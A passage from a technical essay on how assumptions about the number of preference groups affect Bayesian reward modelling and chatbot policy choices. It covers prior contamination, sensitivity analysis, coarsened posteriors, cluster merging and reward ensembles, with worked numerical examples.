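The products add up to 2.5, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. If the developer mixes in a prior q that gives the three values of K probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the posterior probability of three groups becomes

[(1 − ε) × 0.30 + ε × 2q₃] / [(1 − ε) × 2.5 + ε × (q₁ + 4q₂ + 2q₃)]

The developer needs to check only three of the infinitely many choices of q, the ones that put all of ε on a single value. As *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) points out, every prior in the class is an average of the priors these choices produce. The expression above is one linear function of q divided by another, so it always reaches its highest and lowest values among these three choices.

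Putting all of ε on K = 3 gives the highest probability of three groups. With ε at 0.1, this is (0.27 + 0.20) / (2.25 + 0.20) = 0.19. The lowest comes from putting all of ε on the rival with the largest marginal likelihood, K = 2, which gives 0.27 / (2.25 + 0.40) = 0.10. In general, let p₀ be the base posterior probability of a hypothesis, m₀ the total of the products, L the marginal likelihood of the hypothesis and M the largest marginal likelihood among its rivals. Then

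highest = [(1 − ε)m₀p₀ + εL] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL]

lowest = (1 − ε)m₀p₀ / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εM]

The probability that there are three groups can rise by 7 percentage points but fall by only 2, because the contamination can add probability directly to a hypothesis but can reduce it only by diluting it.

### Does policy A still win?

Whether a range of 0.10 to 0.19 matters depends on the decision, even though the range seems narrow and three groups remain unlikely under every prior in the class. Suppose the developer choosing between the earlier chatbot policies A and B wants the one with the higher expected reward for the worst-off group. If all 100 people are alike, A is better by 0.150. If there are two groups, A is better for the worst-off group by 0.075. If the bloc of two people is a real third group, A is worse for them by 0.400.

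Under the base prior, A's expected advantage is 0.16 × 0.150 + 0.72 × 0.075 − 0.12 × 0.400 = +0.030, so the developer would choose A. With ε at 0.1 and all of it on K = 3, the advantage falls to about −0.005 and the developer would choose B. The choice of A is therefore not robust at that level of doubt, even though the probability of three groups never exceeds 0.19. Such a small probability can change the choice because A's loss under K = 3 is more than five times its gain under K = 2.

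| ε | Probability of three groups | A's expected advantage for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | +0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 to 0.16 | +0.013 to +0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.19 | −0.005 to +0.037 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 to 0.27 | −0.042 to +0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.51 | −0.161 to +0.064 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.400 to +0.150 |

The developer can find the value of ε at which the lowest advantage reaches zero, rather than settling on one value in advance. That value is about 0.086, which corresponds to a prior probability of 22% for three groups instead of 15%. It is hard to argue that anyone's prior on the number of groups is accurate to within 7 percentage points. By contrast, a developer who maximises the average reward over people can ignore the table, because A is better by 0.150 whatever K is.

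If better data raised the marginal likelihood of two groups to 16 and of three groups to 4, the lowest advantage at ε = 0.1 would be +0.021, and A would win under every prior in the class.

Robustness depends on the class of priors allowed as well as on ε. An analyst might object that a prior with all its probability on three groups is absurd, and allow only priors under which three groups are no more probable than two. The worst of these splits ε equally between K = 2 and K = 3. A's advantage is then at least +0.017 when ε is 0.1, so A wins under every prior in the class. Two careful analysts can therefore disagree about whether the same decision is robust because they disagree about which priors to allow.

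This calculation also varies only the prior on K and takes the marginal likelihoods as given. Raising the marginal likelihood of three groups from 2 to 3.25, a factor of about 1.6, would eliminate A's advantage even with the same prior on K. A change of that size could easily happen. In the earlier example of two blocs, widening the prior on the groups' average weights from a standard deviation of 1 to 10 changed the Bayes factor ninefold. A fuller analysis would combine a class of priors with a class of likelihoods and compute a posterior for each pair.

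### Predicting the effect of small changes

With three values of K, a developer can check every extreme case by hand. For a Dirichlet process mixture fitted to thousands of people, there is no short list of priors to try, and testing each one may require refitting the model. Local sensitivity analysis requires only one fit. It calculates how fast the conclusion changes as the prior starts to change, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the conclusion under other priors.

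The rate is often easy to compute. Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)*, give the standard formula for a posterior average. If ω is a number that controls the prior, then

rate of change of the average of H = Cov(H, ∂ log prior / ∂ω)

where H is the quantity of interest and Cov is the covariance under the current posterior. An analyst who already has samples from the posterior can estimate this without refitting anything.

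In the policy example, H is A's advantage. Suppose ω raises the log prior weight on three groups. The covariance is then the posterior probability of three groups times the difference between A's advantage in that case and its average advantage, 0.12 × (−0.400 − 0.030) = −0.052. The same calculation gives +0.019 for one group and +0.032 for two. These three values are a simple case of an influence function, which gives the conclusion's response to extra prior weight on each possible number of groups. The analyst can predict the effect of any small change in the prior by multiplying each value by the corresponding change in log weight and adding the results.

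The prediction is approximate. The straight line implies that the prior weight on three groups would have to rise by a factor of 1.8 to cancel A's advantage, but the exact factor is 1.6.

The influence function also gives the most damaging change of a given size. If the log weights can move by at most δ, the worst case for A raises the log weight by δ wherever the influence is negative and lowers it by δ everywhere else. This change multiplies the prior instead of adding to it. In *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019) study a multiplicative version of the contamination class, in which the new prior is proportional to π₀^(1−ε) × q^ε.

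### Flowers, genes and birds

In *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied these ideas to Dirichlet process mixtures and related models. They varied the concentration parameter α and the shape of the distribution from which the stick-breaking fractions are drawn. They fitted the models by variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form. They then refitted the models under new priors to check the predictions.

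Their first data set contains four measurements of each of 150 iris flowers from three species. As α rose from 0.1 to 4, the number of clusters expected under the prior rose from 1.5 to 15, but the expected number in the sample, given the measurements, stayed close to three. Even the worst change in the shape of the prior with δ = 1, which produced a distribution the researchers considered unreasonable, had little effect.

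The number of clusters predicted in another 150 flowers, however, ranged from 3.0 to 5.6. The urn scheme explains nearly all of this range, since it predicts about 0.07 new clusters in the next 150 flowers if α is 0.1 and 2.7 if α is 4. The measurements show clearly how the observed flowers divide but give much less information about species that nobody has picked yet, so the prediction depends heavily on the prior. Similarly, a developer's preference data would show how many kinds of people are in a survey more clearly than how many kinds will use the product.

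The second analysis grouped 1,000 mouse genes by how their activity changed after infection with influenza. The researchers wanted to know which genes belonged together, so they computed the probability that each pair shared a cluster. They started with α at 6, then tried 0.1, which implies a prior expectation of about 2 clusters, and 12, which implies about 50. No pair's probability changed by more than about 0.03, because changing α mostly altered the prior where the influence function was small. The researchers then used the influence function to design a prior that would shift the results more. It changed the probabilities about ten times as much, but probably not enough to alter any scientific conclusion.

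The third data set gave less reassuring results. It contains the genotypes of 155 Taita thrushes, an endangered species from forest fragments in southeast Kenya. The model treats each bird's ancestry as a mixture of populations, and with α set to 3 it found three main populations. Most birds at the Mbololo site came from one population and most at Ngangao from another, but a few at each site had substantial ancestry from the other, which suggests past migration.

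Giordano and colleagues looked for the prior that most reduced each sign of migration. For six unusual birds at Mbololo, the worst-case prior with δ = 1 nearly halved the estimated share of Ngangao ancestry. For four unusual birds at Ngangao, the estimated share of Mbololo ancestry fell less. A conservation report based on a single prior would have made the two findings look equally secure.

The number of bird populations was even more fragile. The expected number of populations with any genetic material assigned to them climbed almost to the model's cap of 20 as α approached 7. When the very small populations were ignored, the number stayed between two and four as α ranged from 0.5 to 7. Nearly empty populations caused most of this sensitivity, as with the spurious clusters described earlier.

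### When the straight line misleads

Local methods can mislead when people disagree widely about priors, because the rate of change at one prior may not describe what happens far from it. In the thrush data, refitting with α lowered to 0.5 reduced the number of substantial populations from three to two, but the linear approximation still predicted three. For one bird, refitting under a worst-case prior sharply increased the share of one population, and the approximation missed the increase. In that case, one of the model's parameters rose and then fell as the prior changed, while the linear approximation kept rising.

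The direction of the change in the prior can also matter. In an earlier study of the iris data, *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Liu, Giordano and colleagues (2018) varied α from 0.5 to 15. Their predictions were more accurate when they started from a prior that gave many clusters and moved towards fewer. A linear approximation made at α = 13 worked across the whole range, but one made at α = 3 did not.

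Multiplicative changes to a prior cannot test values that the prior excludes, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. If a developer fixes K at 2, a local analysis of this kind will show no sensitivity to three groups, however well three groups fit the data. Additive contamination does include priors that allow excluded values, but a straight-line approximation can then overstate the sensitivity. Suppose that in the policy example K = 4, which the base prior excludes, had a marginal likelihood of 100. With ε at 0.1, the exact posterior probability of four groups could reach 0.82, while the straight line would predict 4, an impossible probability that would alert the analyst to the error.

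Giordano and colleagues prove that their multiplicative approximation is accurate for all changes below a certain size, whatever their direction, though the theorem does not specify that size. They also show that the additive changes they considered cannot have the same guarantee with their variational fitting method. Two priors can be close in the additive sense while one is nearly zero over a small region, and the fit can be very sensitive to that region.

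In their rejoinder, Giordano and colleagues largely accept the objection. They argue that showing a derivative extrapolates well is harder than computing it. They also do not treat a large derivative as proof of fragility, since it may come from a prior that nobody would hold. A more modest use of the derivative is to identify which priors deserve a full refit. For the mouse genes, refitting took 20 to 30 seconds and computing the derivative took about 3, after which each new prediction took about a thousandth of a second. An analyst could therefore screen thousands of priors and refit only the few that seem likely to change the conclusion.

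### Varying only what the data cannot revise

Some conclusions depend on a prior that no amount of data will change. For such cases, *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) presents a method that splits the prior into two parts. The first part concerns quantities that the data identify, such as the share of people who pick each response. The second, which the paper calls unrevisable, concerns the quantity of interest given those identified quantities. The method keeps a single prior for the first part and allows every possible prior for the second.

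In the earlier example of opposed values, the developer can learn from single answers only that people with weights β outnumber people with weights −β by 20% of the population. Suppose the developer knows β, and everyone outside these two groups is indifferent. If a share x of the population has weights −β, then a share x + 0.2 has weights β and the remaining 0.8 − 2x is indifferent. That remainder can't be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

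A conventional analysis with an even prior over that interval would report that 20% of people hold the opposed values, however many answers it used. Giacomini and Kitagawa's method reports the range of averages that the different priors produce, 0 to 40%. More answers would measure the 20% surplus more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range. Because the range includes zero, a developer could see that the answers don't establish whether this minority exists.

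The method also gives a robust credible region, an interval that has at least a chosen posterior probability under every prior in the class. If the surplus is 20% with a standard error of 2 points, the 90% region for the minority runs from 0 to about 41%. About one point of that width comes from sampling error, and the rest comes from what cannot be learned from the question. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that with enough data the set of averages converges to the true range of possible values, with any gaps in that range filled in.

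Economists developed these tools mainly for models of how shocks affect an economy. *SVARs with breaks* (2024), for example, uses them where several accounts of such shocks fit the same data. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) brings a similar idea closer to preference learning. In many models of choice, the set of possible parameter values depends only on the probability of each response in each situation. The paper therefore puts a flexible prior on those probabilities, updates it, and finds which parameter values each plausible set of probabilities allows. It also proves that the resulting set of parameter values is consistent under suitable conditions, and provides a version for misspecified models.

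### Estimating a share without a list of groups

The number of groups an analyst lists can also change the conclusion. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and the analyst wants the probability that the next person does too. A common approach is to start with a uniform prior over the groups' shares, which amounts to adding one imaginary person to every group. If the analyst lists three groups, the answer is 21/1,003 = 0.0209. If the analyst divides the other 980 people more finely and lists 100 groups, it is 21/1,100 = 0.0191, although nothing about the minority has changed.

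Walley (1996) considers this problem using a bag of marbles whose possible colours are unknown. He argues that the probability of drawing a red marble should not depend on how finely we classify the other colours. His imprecise Dirichlet model achieves this by using a set of priors. Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes the set as all Dirichlet priors with the same total weight s, divided among the groups in every possible way. The weight s works like a number of imaginary observations. If none of them belongs to the minority, the probability for the next person is at its lowest, and if all of them do, it is at its highest:

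lowest = a / (n + s), highest = (a + s) / (n + s)

Here a is the number of people observed in the minority and n is the sample size. With a = 20, n = 1,000 and s = 2, the bounds are 0.0200 and 0.0220. The formula does not include the number of groups, so splitting or merging the other groups does not change the bounds.

The analyst still has to choose s. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) explains that as s approaches zero, the model's conclusions become overconfident, and after a single observation the probability that the next person belongs to the same group approaches 1. As s grows, the bounds approach 0 and 1 whatever the data. Walley suggests a value between 1 and 2. Bernard supports a value of at least 1, partly because with two groups and s = 1, the bounds on the probability of a one-sided hypothesis contain the results from several standard Bayesian priors and from conventional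 significance tests.

These bounds measure only how much the estimate depends on the prior, so they are not a margin of error for the minority's true share. Sampling error is larger here, with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 1.5% or 2.8%.

### When the range is too wide to use

The formula also assumes that the analyst can see which group each person belongs to. In a reward model, the groups are latent, so the analyst has to infer them from choices. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves that the method then fails if every observation has some chance of coming from any group. The bounds on the probability that the next person belongs to a given group stay at 0 and 1 however much data the analyst collects. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every group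 has some chance of making every choice, so the result applies to preference groups inferred in this way.

The cause is a few extreme priors in the set, which put almost all their probability on there being no minority. When membership is visible, observing a single member rules out a share of zero, and those priors have to be revised. When the analyst sees only choices, someone who picks the minority's favourite response might be an unusual member of the majority. Any finite number of choices then has a positive probability even if there is no minority, and the set always contains a prior extreme enough to outweigh them. Piatti and colleagues use the example of a medical test to show that even a tiny error rate has this effect. An analyst with one ordinary prior could safely ignore that error rate, but one using this set of priors could not.

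Critics of robust Bayesian analysis complain more broadly that a class of priors wide enough to be safe gives answers too vague to use. In the last row of the ε table, for example, allowing every prior makes every probability of three groups possible. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) computes the best possible bounds on posterior values over given sets of priors, and the other 2013 paper on brittleness shows how strongly the results depend on the kind of set. Conclusions can be robust when a few numbers describe the class, such as a range of means and variances, but the same method can produce extremely unstable conclusions when the analyst specifies only a few features of the prior and leaves everything else free. The paper also suggests a trade-off between stability and learning, because a posterior that responds to data can also respond to changes in the prior.

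But the complaint is stronger in some cases than in others. The range of 0 to 40% for the opposed minority is wide because the question cannot distinguish opposition from indifference, and the data alone cannot narrow it. The range of 0 to 1 in the latent version of Walley's model is wide because the set includes priors that almost no one holds. Piatti and colleagues conclude that analysts should look for prior beliefs that are weak but stronger than those Walley's model allows. For preference groups, that might mean excluding priors that make it nearly certain a minority is absent.

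Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that for unidentified quantities, a single prior and the class of all possible priors can both be poor descriptions of what a researcher knows. Their method starts from a stated belief and allows for doubt about it. A simple version applies ε-contamination to the opposed minority. If the base prior is uniform between 0 and 40% and ε is 0.1, the average ranges from 18% to 22%. This range looks far more useful than 0 to 40%, but the answers did nothing to narrow it, so it is only as good as the analyst's reasons for the base prior.

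## Can the dependence on assumed groups be reduced?

Some methods meant to reduce this dependence still count groups but tolerate small errors in the model. Others avoid recovering groups, or describe each person individually. Each method replaces the assumption about groups with a different one, which may be easier or harder to defend.

### Coarsening the data

Mixture models tend to add groups as a sample grows because, with enough data, even a slight error in the assumed shape of a group becomes detectable. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) addresses this with a coarsened posterior, which weights each set of groups by how likely it was to produce data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data as in ordinary Bayesian updating.

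They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and treat the allowed distance as unknown, with an average of 1/c. The result is approximately the same as ordinary updating with the likelihood raised to the power

1 / (1 + n/c)

where n is the number of people. (The paper writes c as α, but it has nothing to do with the concentration parameter.) Statisticians call this tempering the likelihood. It makes n people count as nc/(n + c) people, which is always less than c. If c is 100, a sample of 10,000 carries the weight of 99.

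Suppose 51% of 100,000 votes favour response a, and an analyst wants to know whether people are evenly split. The extra point might come from something trivial, such as which response the website showed first. If the analyst initially considers an exactly even split and an unknown split equally likely, ordinary updating gives the even split a probability of about one in two million. If the analyst expects distortions of about 2 points, Miller and Dunson's rule sets c at 1,250, and the probability of an even split becomes 96%. If 56% of votes favoured a, that probability would be only 0.4%, so the method can still detect differences larger than the expected distortion.

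Miller and Dunson tested the method on group counts by simulating two equal groups whose values followed lopsided bell curves, then fitting symmetrical normal components to between 20 and 10,000 observations. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior favoured more and more groups, while the coarsened posterior, with c set to 100, kept favouring two. The coarsened posterior also fitted the data less closely, so an analyst who only wants predictions has little reason to use it.

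The analyst now has to choose c instead of K. When Miller and Dunson analysed the speeds of 4,215 galaxies, values of c between about 100 and 500 gave groups that matched the three or four visible in a plot, while larger values split them into smaller ones. They present varying c as a way to examine data at different levels of detail, and say they would like a method for learning c from the data.

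The derivation of the tempered likelihood is better justified when there are only finitely many possible records, as with preference data from a fixed set of two-way choices. But tempering cannot help with a quantity that the data do not identify, because a likelihood ratio of 1 stays 1 when raised to any power.

Coarsening can also hide real minorities. With c at 100, a minority of 2% never counts as more than two people, whether the sample contains 200 of its members or 2,000.

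### Checking each group separately

Coarsening limits the error of the whole mixture, so it can fail when the model describes some groups worse than others. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (Li and Huggins, 2024) demonstrates this with 10,000 observations from two equally sized groups. The coarsened posterior worked well when both groups were equally skewed, but when one was much more skewed than the other, it used extra components to describe the more skewed group.

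Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, repeated the demonstration and added three cases in which the groups made up 95% and 5% of the data. Coarsening found an extra component in all three.

Both papers propose checking the fit of each component instead. The analyst fits models with one group, two groups and so on, and uses each model's membership probabilities to work out which observations belong to each component. Next, the analyst measures the mismatch D_k between the observations in component k and the shape the model assumes for it. In the 2026 version, the loss for a model with K groups is

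Σ max(0, D_k − ρ), summed over k = 1, …, K

where ρ is the mismatch the analyst will tolerate in any one component. The method picks the smallest K with the lowest loss. Here is an invented example:

| Groups fitted | Mismatch of each component | Loss if ρ = 0.05 | Loss if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.08, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The method picks three groups if ρ is 0.05 and two if it is 0.1. To choose ρ, Li and colleagues recommend using similar data in which the true groups are known. Without such data, they plot the losses against ρ and take the first number of groups that stays best over a wide range of ρ, though someone still has to decide how wide that range must be. In the example, three groups are best only when ρ is below 0.08, while two are best from 0.08 to 0.90, so the analyst would report two.

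The 2024 version multiplied each component's excess mismatch by the number of observations in it. The 2026 loss omits this weighting, so a badly described group of 20 people matters as much as a badly described group of 2,000.

Li and colleagues prove that the method finds the true number of groups as data accumulate, under two main conditions. The first is that, with the true number, no component's mismatch exceeds ρ. The second is that every smaller number fits the data clearly worse. The second condition can fail when each person makes only a few choices. If each person answers the same question with two options three times, two groups can match any population's answers exactly, so nothing in the data would lead the method to choose more.

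The evidence comes mostly from biology. Of 12 sets of cell measurements, the researchers used six to choose ρ and six to test it. The same ρ worked best for all six training sets, whereas the best c for coarsening had varied widely between them. The two methods were equally accurate on the test sets, but the new one took 2 hours and coarsening took 30. A much older rule, which stops adding clusters when another one would not make the data much more compact, did slightly better than both.

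Across 80 gene datasets with 2 to 16 cell types each, the median error in the number of types was two too many with one measure of mismatch and one too few with another, so the choice of measure is a further assumption. These tests also provide little evidence about small minorities, because every cell type in the gene data had 500 cells and each group in the main simulations had a share of at least 5%.

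### Merging tiny clusters

An analyst can also fit an ordinary model and then merge surplus groups. Guha and co-workers published a procedure for doing this with Dirichlet process mixtures in 2021. It merges components that lie close together and absorbs those with very small shares into their neighbours, using thresholds that shrink as the sample grows. Alamichel and colleagues extended it to other priors, including models with K set too high, and proved that it estimates the number of groups consistently if the assumed form of the components is correct.

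The procedure works because the combined share of spurious clusters in a Dirichlet process mixture shrinks as the sample grows. A threshold that falls more slowly than this share will eventually remove the spurious clusters while keeping every real group. But spurious clusters still hold on the order of 1% of a sample of 10,000, so a study needs considerably more than 10,000 people to safely separate a real minority of 1% from them.

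Ignoring clusters below a fixed size can leave in false groups and remove real ones. In tests with groups of 95% and 5%, Li and colleagues ignored clusters with less than 2% of the data, but coarsening still reported three groups instead of two in two of the three cases. The same cutoff would have removed a real minority of 1%.

Merging rarely matters for predictions, but it can change a decision made by the maximin rule, as it did in the earlier example of 100 chatbot users. Before merging a suspicious cluster, a developer can test it by asking its members new questions. If the cluster arose by chance, their answers should look like everyone else's, whereas members of a real minority should continue to differ.

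### Matching people's votes without finding groups

Halpern and colleagues fit an ensemble of reward functions instead of trying to recover groups, so they don't have to count the groups. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score a response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error, ε, is the average squared difference between this weight and this share over random prompts and pairs of responses.

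They prove that the number of functions needed is at most proportional to 1/ε. A simple version of the argument is to draw k people at random and use their reward functions as the ensemble. If a share p of the population prefers response a, the share in the sample has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected calibration error is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible sample must do as well as the average. With 25 functions, the error is at most 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points between the ensemble's share and the population's. Reducing the gap to 5 points takes 100 functions.

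This bound does not depend on how many kinds of people exist. The number of functions determines how accurately the ensemble matches the votes, so a developer can choose that number without claiming anything about the population.

The argument shows that a good ensemble exists, but a developer cannot build one this way because nobody observes people's complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and exactly known vote shares.

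Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, trains it on the remaining error, and then readjusts all the weights. They tested it on four data sets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, though in one of them the annotators were models. Ensembles of two to four reward models had lower calibration error than any single model that always votes for the same response in a pair, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

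The single model in that comparison is easy to beat. If 70% of people prefer a, a single model that always votes for a has a squared error of 0.09, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 70% and have no error on that pair. Halpern and colleagues count votes this way because a language model trained on a single reward function tends to produce whatever scores highest, however narrow the margin. Their test therefore gives more support for using several models to keep responses varied than for the claim that ensembles predict votes better.

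A well-calibrated ensemble can also leave out a small minority. Halpern and colleagues worry that some functions in an ensemble might represent extreme views. They prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary while adding little calibration error. Suppose 98% of people agree on everything and 2% always prefer the opposite. Removing the function that represents the 2% adds only 0.0004 to the calibration error. By the paper's definition, that function is an outlier even under a lenient threshold of 11 times the lowest achievable disagreement, because it disagrees with a random person 98% of the time, compared with 2% for the majority's function.

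### Who holds which combination of views?

Even perfect calibration leaves open which preferences go together. Suppose half the population wants a chatbot to stay neutral on politics and half wants it to take sides. On a separate prompt about health, half want gentle advice and half want blunt advice. The people who want neutrality might be the same ones who want gentleness, or they might all want bluntness. Both populations produce the same vote shares, and an ensemble of two functions can match either perfectly. But they call for different policies:

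| Population | Chatbot is neutral and gentle | Chatbot is neutral and blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Those who want neutrality also want gentleness | Half get both wishes, half get neither | Everyone gets one wish |
| Those who want neutrality also want bluntness | Everyone gets one wish | Half get both wishes, half get neither |

A developer who wants to help the worst-off would choose the blunt chatbot for the population in the top row and the gentle one for the population in the bottom row, but cannot tell from the vote shares which population is real.

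The same uncertainty can arise within a single prompt. If half the people rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly and b is nobody's favourite. If the rankings are instead b, c, a and a, c, b, every pair still splits evenly, but b is the favourite of half the people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes cannot distinguish such cases, and suggest collecting rankings or asking people to choose the best of several responses.

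How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. One proposal is to pick one of the trained language models for each request, with probability proportional to its weight. This keeps the responses varied even if no function matches a real person. Another is to give each user the language model that best fits their stated preferences, which works well only if the ensemble contains combinations of views that users hold.

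### Describing each person with shared reward functions

When the data record who gave each answer, a developer can model individuals directly. In the approach that Freedman uses, person n's reward for response x is

R_n(x) = w_n1 v_1(x) + … + w_nK v_K(x)

Here v_1 to v_K are reward functions that everyone shares, called bases, and w_n1 to w_nK are person n's weights on them. K is now the number of ways people can differ, rather than the number of kinds of people. Two bases, one for accuracy and one for brevity, are enough to describe people who trade off the two in any proportion.

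The bases still limit what the model can learn about a new user. Suppose they cover accuracy and brevity, and the user cares only about politeness, which is unrelated to both. The fitted weights will be close to zero however many questions the user answers, and the model will treat the user as indifferent despite their strong preferences.

Restrictions on the weights are also assumptions about how people differ. A common restriction requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to one, so the model can't represent someone who dislikes a quality that one basis rewards unless another basis penalises it. Freedman allows negative weights for this reason. Her method also penalises large weights, which acts as a prior that people's preferences are weak.

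Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values varied along six moral dimensions such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted reward functions agreed with the true ones about which of two new responses was better 86% to 91% of the time. But she gave the model the correct six bases, so the test does not show what happens when a developer has to learn the bases or chooses the wrong number of them.

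The developer had avoided sorting people into groups to learn their preferences, but she still had to decide how many people to include from each century when she used the fitted models to make decisions. She formed "juries" of 30 simulated people and had them vote on responses to three questions under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from the same century, the four rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. When the juries mixed centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, for example, mixed juries usually chose one response under two of the rules and a different one under the other two.

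### Learning a newcomer's values from examples

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* removes K. It trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on choices from many types of people. Given a few choices from a new person as input, the model predicts that person's next choice without further training. The model learned how choices relate to values from a particular population, so that population takes the place of the prior.

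In a simulation, the researchers trained models on a mixture of two kinds of people and tested them on new people from the same mixture and from a third, unfamiliar kind. They compared a simplified transformer with GPT-2, a small language model:

| Model and input | Accuracy for familiar kinds | Accuracy for the unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified transformer, choices only | 94% | 78% |
| Simplified transformer, choices and response times | 88% | 89% |
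| GPT-2, choices only | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-2, choices and response times | 91% | 88% |

The drop in accuracy comes from how the transformer converts two-way choices into preferences, so a different method could avoid it. The paper attributes the drop to a fundamental limit of two-way choices, but its proof covers only the simplified transformer, which averages a newcomer's choices and converts the average into preferences with a fixed linear rule. The true relationship is curved, so a rule that suits the training population can be wrong for other people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, enough varied choices from one person identify that person's weights, and logistic regression, which Freedman uses to fit newcomers, can recover them.

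Response times help because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the paper's model of decision-making, if choosing b counts as +1 and choosing a as −1, then

r(b) − r(a) = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

This gives the transformer a measure of preference strength that it can convert with a linear rule. But the averages come from several people who are assumed to share one reward function, which brings back the assumption of preference groups. A test on 42 people's food choices also treated a small set of participants as one new type. After 16 example choices, response times raised accuracy for the new type from 63% to 71%. A developer would also need to allow for people who answer slowly out of habit or because a response is long.

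### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the analyst wants to conclude, and on whether the data link each person's answers.

| Conclusion | Remedy most likely to help | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted choices | Shared bases if the data identify people; a pairwise calibrated ensemble if they do not | Accuracy for several numbers of bases or functions, with separate figures for people unlike the training sample |
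| Number of groups | Component-level selection, with coarsening as a check | The number found at each level of tolerated mismatch, and how many answers each person gave |
| Who belongs to which group | Individual weights on shared bases instead of group labels | Each person's range of plausible weights or, if labels are necessary, how often they change with the model's settings |
| Choice of policy | None by itself | The policy chosen with small clusters kept and with them merged, and the result for each cluster |

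An analyst who can still collect data should consider repeated or three-option questions first, because they can provide information that no method of analysis can create. Reporting "two groups at most levels of tolerance, three at the strictest" is more informative than reporting only "two groups".

For policy choices, the safest procedure is to check which policy wins across a reasonable range of priors, both with the small clusters kept separate and with them merged. If the same policy wins every time, the developer does not need to know the number of groups. Otherwise, the developer can identify the clusters that change the result and spend the remaining budget on asking the people in them more questions.
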